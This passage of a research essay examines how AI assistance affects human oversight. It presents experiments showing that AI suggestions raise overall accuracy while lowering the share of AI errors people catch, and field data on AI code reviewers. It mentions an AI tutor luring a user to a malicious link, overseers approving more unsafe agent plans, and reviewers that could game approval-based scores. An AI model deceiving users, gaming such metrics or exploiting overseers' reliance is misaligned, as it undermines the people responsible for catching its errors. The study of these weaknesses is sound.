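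Results on individual questions give better evidence of harm. On 15 of the study's 191 low-confidence questions, neither suggestion was right, and most people with help answered incorrectly while most people without help answered correctly. Some of these questions required tedious work, such as working through deeply nested logical expressions, and people may have used the suggestions as a shortcut. Some of the reversals are probably due to chance, since there were only about three people per question. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving readers of a long story a specific idea to look for.

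In the other condition, the model divided each question into smaller ones, asked people for help with those it was unsure about, and combined the results into a final answer. This worked well when the parts were separate facts to look up. It failed on all 17 test questions about deception, including nine that most unaided people had answered correctly.

In one of these conversations, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a lesson on gardening. The model divided the task into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of the questions was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people never got to judge the issue that mattered. A critique could fail in the same way if it drew an overseer's attention to minor points and left out the main issue.

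### Higher accuracy with fewer corrections

Average accuracy can rise even as people catch fewer of an assistant's mistakes. Let *a* be the share of cases where the assistant is right, *q*₁ people's accuracy in those cases and *q*₀ their accuracy in the rest. Then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = a\,q_1 + (1-a)\,q_0$$

Suppose an assistant is right in 80 of 100 cases.

| Overseer | Correct when the assistant is right | Correct when the assistant is wrong | Correct overall |
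|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| With help | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |

With help, the overseer is right 80 times instead of 70, but catches only four of the assistant's mistakes instead of ten. An overseer who copied every answer from the assistant would also be right 80 times. If the overseer's purpose is to catch the AI's mistakes, the higher accuracy is misleading.

As an assistant improves, people's overall accuracy becomes a worse measure of how well they catch its mistakes. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, people could go from catching half its mistakes to catching none and lose only 2.5 points of overall accuracy. A three-point gain in accuracy on the cases where the assistant is right would more than offset that loss.

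*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a much larger study, with 35,613 judgments from 416 people. The tasks included checking facts, detecting lies by an AI and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe. For each of the 3,957 items, three people answered without help, three saw up to three suggested answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, and three worked through subtasks prepared by Gemini. Each group's decision was its most common answer.

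| Help | Model right | Model wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers from Sonnet | +7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | +11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Gemini was right on about 63% of the items. The gain on those items added 7.3 points to overall accuracy and the loss on the others subtracted 5.3, which leaves the published increase of two points. People corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors with the subtasks, although the average alone would suggest that the subtasks had helped.

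The loss also leaves less to gain from combining people with AI. Unaided people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items. With suggestions from Sonnet, this share fell to about 7%. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided people would be right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. In practice, choosing between them is hard. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of methods and data, and even the best rule for choosing between sources in each combination scored on average 0.3 points below using whichever source was better overall.

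In one of the tasks, which was close to real oversight, people had to decide whether detailed plans by an AI agent were safe. Without help, they recognized 89.7% of the unsafe plans. They recognized 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with subtasks, although they got better at approving safe plans. Both kinds of help seem to have made people more willing to approve plans, including plans that could be dangerous.

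The study has important weaknesses. The researchers recruited the groups separately and had no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also defined "model wrong" using answers that Sonnet and Gemini had given on their own, which weren't necessarily the suggestions people saw. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people.

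Other results show more directly that people struggled to pick out correct suggestions. When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who chose one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about AI lies and 16% of the time on a set about conversations. Choosing at random would have done much better. People couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer may have come with a more convincing explanation, or people may have been prone to the same mistakes as Sonnet.

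### From suggested answers to critiques

Only some of these studies tested critiques. Saunders and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues did, but they mainly measured how many flaws people found. Wen and colleagues tested how people judge a solver's work without help. Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues tested suggested answers and subtasks. Jain and colleagues tested a fact-checking assistant, but raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were in effect reading a critique of Gemini's sentence. That study therefore provides the most direct evidence here that a critique with a verdict can cause over-reliance.

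Suggested answers and critiques may mislead people in different ways. People can copy a mistake from a wrong suggestion. A critic can miss a real flaw or raise a false objection, which may lead an overseer to reject a good answer. A false objection gives the overseer a claim to check, and contractors using CriticGPT deleted many of its comments. But model judges sometimes accepted false objections without checking them, and hurried people might do the same.

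Flaws that the critic misses may be harder to deal with, because the overseer has no claim to check. If a critique lists two small problems, the overseer might assume that the critic would have mentioned a large one. CriticGPT's contractors added few comments of their own. They may have made this assumption, or they may have been unable to find anything more.

Researchers could test this by giving people answers whose flaws the critic had missed, and comparing how often people found those flaws with and without the critique. They would also need correct answers that the critic had wrongly objected to. They could use both sets to measure *q*₀, the overseer's accuracy when the critic is wrong. Average accuracy or the number of flaws found can't replace this measure.

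## Observation of AI reviewers in use

AI reviewers in everyday use comment on far more work than any experiment could cover, but there are rarely known correct answers to check their comments against. Companies instead record whether anyone acted on a comment. Most of these records come from code review, in which a developer submits a pull request (a proposed change to a program) and others comment on it before it takes effect.

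### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the reviewer that checks every pull request at OpenAI. It is part of Codex, the company's coding model, so the same model writes and reviews code. OpenAI trained it specifically for review, aiming for fewer wrong or unimportant comments, but the post doesn't describe the reward used in training. The reviewer can run code and read all the files in a project's repository, whereas most earlier reviewers saw little beyond the changed lines. When the researchers gave GPT-5 this wider access, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms.

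They want the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. If a comment has a chance *p* of being correct, this means

$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

*S* is the loss that a correct comment prevents, *V* is the effort of checking the comment, and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. Suppose checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. If catching a bug would save ten hours, the reviewer should report it when it is at least 5% likely to be real. The threshold rises to 38% if catching the flaw would save one hour, and to 94% if it would save 12 minutes. These thresholds depend on the reader's time, which a revision reward leaves out.

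Trębacz and colleagues accept that the AI reviewer will miss some bugs, because developers tend to bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. They also argue against using one critic for both training and review. A check that scores programs during training can be oversensitive and use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer for people has to work out what the developer intended and earn their trust.

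By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, often with help from Codex. More than 80% of the reactions that people left on comments were positive.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely. People made a change after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. The gap might exist because the reviewer raises more false alarms about Codex's code, or because people follow up less on code they didn't write.

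In another test, they varied how much computation the reviewer could use and counted how many known bugs it found. It found more bugs in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as they reduced the computation. A model may have trouble detecting the kinds of mistakes it makes. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it doesn't measure how many errors both Codex and people missed.

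Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that OpenAI was already starting to see people rely on the reviewer this way. A clean review is especially easy to misread when the reviewer avoids false alarms. Suppose 20 of 100 pull requests contain a serious bug, and the reviewer flags 10 of those and 4 of the sound ones. Of the 86 that pass without comment, 10 still contain a serious bug, so a clean review lowers the risk only from 20% to about 12%.

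### AI feedback for peer reviewers

OpenAI's figures have no comparison group, and some authors might have made the same change without the comment. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized study of scientific peer review with a comparison group. An AI system checked the reviews that researchers wrote for ICLR 2025, a large AI conference, and criticized vague comments, questions that the submitted paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the feedback, and reviewers were free to ignore it.

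The researchers randomly divided the submitted papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews were eligible for feedback. This gave them 22,467 reviews selected for feedback and 22,364 controls. The system sent feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews. It classified most of the others as good enough already, and withheld a few pieces of feedback that failed its automatic quality checks.

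Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the controls. The 26.6% excludes reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, which could exaggerate the effect. Even if reviewers revised none of those, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the feedback clearly caused many revisions. A model that compared the reviews before and after revision estimated that reviewers had adopted 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions, or about 18%.

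To judge quality, two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them, so the result doesn't apply to every revised review. Revised reviews were also an average of 80 words longer than the originals, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that length easily sways people who rate reviews.

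The comparison tested whether reviews had become clearer, more specific and more useful to authors, but not whether their criticisms were correct. One reviewer complained that a paper covered only image classification. The feedback included a sample question about how the method might extend to object detection or segmentation, and the reviewer copied it into the review word for word. The review became more specific, but this doesn't show that the reviewer understood the issue any better.

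In another case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on the Llama model, and the feedback pointed to a table with results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 instead. Such factual corrections were rare because the system had to be certain and quote the relevant passage.

The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers in the feedback groups and 30.8% for the others, which was not a significant difference. Zou and Thakkar point out in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* that the system was meant to improve the discussion, not to argue for or against papers.

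### How often developers adopt AI suggestions

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026), the largest independent comparison of AI and human code reviewers, found that developers acted on AI reviews much less often than OpenAI reported. The study covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers proposed and 56.5% of those that people proposed. A suggestion counted as adopted if the final code had moved closer to it and the pull request was merged.

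Part of the gap may exist because a human reviewer can often withhold approval until the author responds, while an author can usually ignore an AI reviewer without consequences.

The researchers also examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply and found that only 28.7% were incorrect. In 24.0% of cases, the developer had fixed the problem another way, so the critic may have been right about the bug. Other suggestions were unnecessary, conflicted with the developer's preferences, or had to wait for later work.

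Zhong and colleagues measured how adopted suggestions changed the size and structure of the code, but didn't test whether the suggestions were correct. Adopted AI suggestions added more complexity than human ones and more lines, an average of 0.24 per suggestion compared with 0.09. These differences are small, and fixing a bug may require extra lines, so they are weak evidence about correctness.

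The measured rate at which developers act on AI reviewers' comments also depends heavily on how researchers define acting on a comment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counts a comment as resolved when someone marked it so on GitHub, which a developer can do without changing any code. Cursor, which sells a reviewer called Bugbot, has a model judge whether the final code addresses the comment. *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* (Zhao) gives Cursor's results for several products.

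| Reviewer | Marked as resolved (Cynthia and colleagues) | Addressed in the final code (Zhao) |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 72.9% | 46.7% |
| Cursor | 67.2% | 78.1% |
| Codex | 54.8% | 45.1% |

Copilot leads by one measure and Cursor by the other. The two analyses also covered different projects, and Cursor has a commercial interest in the result. Marking is also unreliable because developers accept some comments that are never marked as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved and found that the developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them.

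### Why the rate of action doesn't measure accuracy

Let *p* be the share of comments that are correct, *a*₁ the chance that someone acts on a correct comment, and *a*₀ the chance that someone acts on a wrong one. The rate of action is then

$$r = p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{r-a_0}{a_1-a_0}$$

OpenAI's rate of 52.7% is compatible with very different levels of accuracy. The first two columns here are invented.

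| Correct comments acted on | Wrong comments acted on | Share of comments that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 87% |
| 90% | 10% | 53% |
| 95% | 40% | 23% |

In the first row, the reviewer is usually right, but busy developers ignore many of its comments. In the last row, it is usually wrong, and developers act on its comments too readily. OpenAI's human evaluation makes the last row unlikely for its reviewer, but we can't rule it out just from how often developers act on comments.

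Developers sometimes reject correct AI comments and sometimes act on wrong ones. Trębacz several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and discovered only after an hour's work that the AI reviewer was right. A developer with less time would have dismissed the comment. Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). One interviewee described AI comments that make no sense but look plausible, so that people "change the code to do it that way and introduce problems". If success is measured by how many comments are followed by changes, these harmful comments count as successes.

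Developers sometimes reject valid comments. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), Lin, Liang and colleagues studied 31,073 comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit that had received a reply, fewer than a tenth of its comments in the same projects. Developers accepted 36% of them. They rejected about 24% as false alarms and another 24% that were valid but conflicted with their intentions or preferences. For instance, one developer had deliberately left error handling out of a prototype. GPT-5.1 sorted most of the comments based on these replies, so a "false alarm" is one the developer considered false.

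Cursor tries to improve Bugbot, its AI code reviewer, by raising the resolution rate, which is the share of reported bugs that developers fix. It treats unresolved comments as false alarms. Kaplan, in *Building a better Bugbot*, describes 40 experiments that raised the rate from 52% to over 70%. A model identifies which bugs were resolved, and the team checked its accuracy with the developers who wrote the code. This check confirms that developers made the suggested changes, but not that the bugs were real. Bugbot now also turns developers' reactions and replies into rules for future reviews.

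Scoring a reviewer by how developers respond to its comments puts it under some of the same pressure as an approval reward. It could improve its score by dropping true comments that take an hour to confirm and keeping plausible ones that developers quickly accept. Cursor has some protection because it also tests its reviewer, Bugbot, on bugs that people have labeled and learns from bugs that human reviewers caught and Bugbot missed. The number of bugs Bugbot reports per review has risen along with its resolution rate, so it hasn't improved its score just by reporting fewer bugs. Trębacz also sees developers' responses as a possible training signal, but warns that relying on them could favor what is easy to measure over what matters most.

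### Comments that only an agent reads

Developers increasingly pass an AI reviewer's comments to an AI agent that edits the code. Cursor has automated this step. Kaplan's *Closing the code review loop with Bugbot Autofix* describes agents that fix the bugs Bugbot reports. A comment used this way has the same role as a critique in the revision experiments. If an agent applied critique B of the `gcd` program, the comment would count as resolved, and the person who approved the change might never learn that the explanation was false.

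In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 89% of those who had seen AI comments on code they were reviewing had checked whether the comments were valid. But 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that, after relying on AI, their review was insufficient. Respondents also said, by 49% to 26%, that code authors had become less able to explain their changes. One interviewee felt like "a pass through back to these LLMs".

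*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that AI-assisted code received less human review than other code across 224 organizations. Someone besides the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that weren't AI-assisted, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% on the rest. People can understand code without commenting on it, so these figures are only indirect evidence of how much they understood.

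### Records that would separate the cases

Companies would need more than a log of edits to find out whether their reviewers are accurate.

| What happened | Effect on the rate of action | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer ignored a correct comment | Lowers it | Re-review confirms the bug, or the bug appears later |
| A developer obeyed a wrong comment | Raises it | Re-review finds no fault in the old code, or the change causes a new bug |
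| A developer fixed the bug another way | May lower it | Someone tests whether the bug is gone, without comparing the code with the suggestion |
| An agent applied a comment that nobody understood | Raises it | The log shows who made the change, and the person who approved it can't say what was wrong |

In a blind re-review, people would judge a random sample of comments against the original code without knowing which ones anyone had acted on. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) used a similar check for review comments on instruction files for AI agents. It compared 1,987 comments with the code and documentation, with two people labeling each, and removed 25 that were false.

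Checking an AI reviewer's comments can be slow and unreliable when the code is complicated. Trębacz reports that even very experienced engineers hired to evaluate the reviewer found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Where possible, re-reviewers should write a test that fails on the old code if the comment is true.

Later defects are easier to count, but the counts are harder to interpret. Trębacz and colleagues report the encouraging result that fewer finished pull requests needed a later bug fix, but they give no figures or comparison group. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) shows why a comparison is necessary. At one company, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written pull request than after other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which earlier defects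 shouldn't affect, so they seem to have been busier in general. The data also didn't show whether a fix concerned the same files as the earlier change.

Companies could also randomize when people see a comment, as the ICLR study randomized who received feedback. For a random share of pull requests, they would hide the AI reviewer's comments until the author and a human reviewer had each recorded a decision. The company could then see which bugs people find unaided and which decisions they change after reading the comments. Combined with blind re-review, this would show how often a wrong comment leads people to replace a correct decision with a wrong one.
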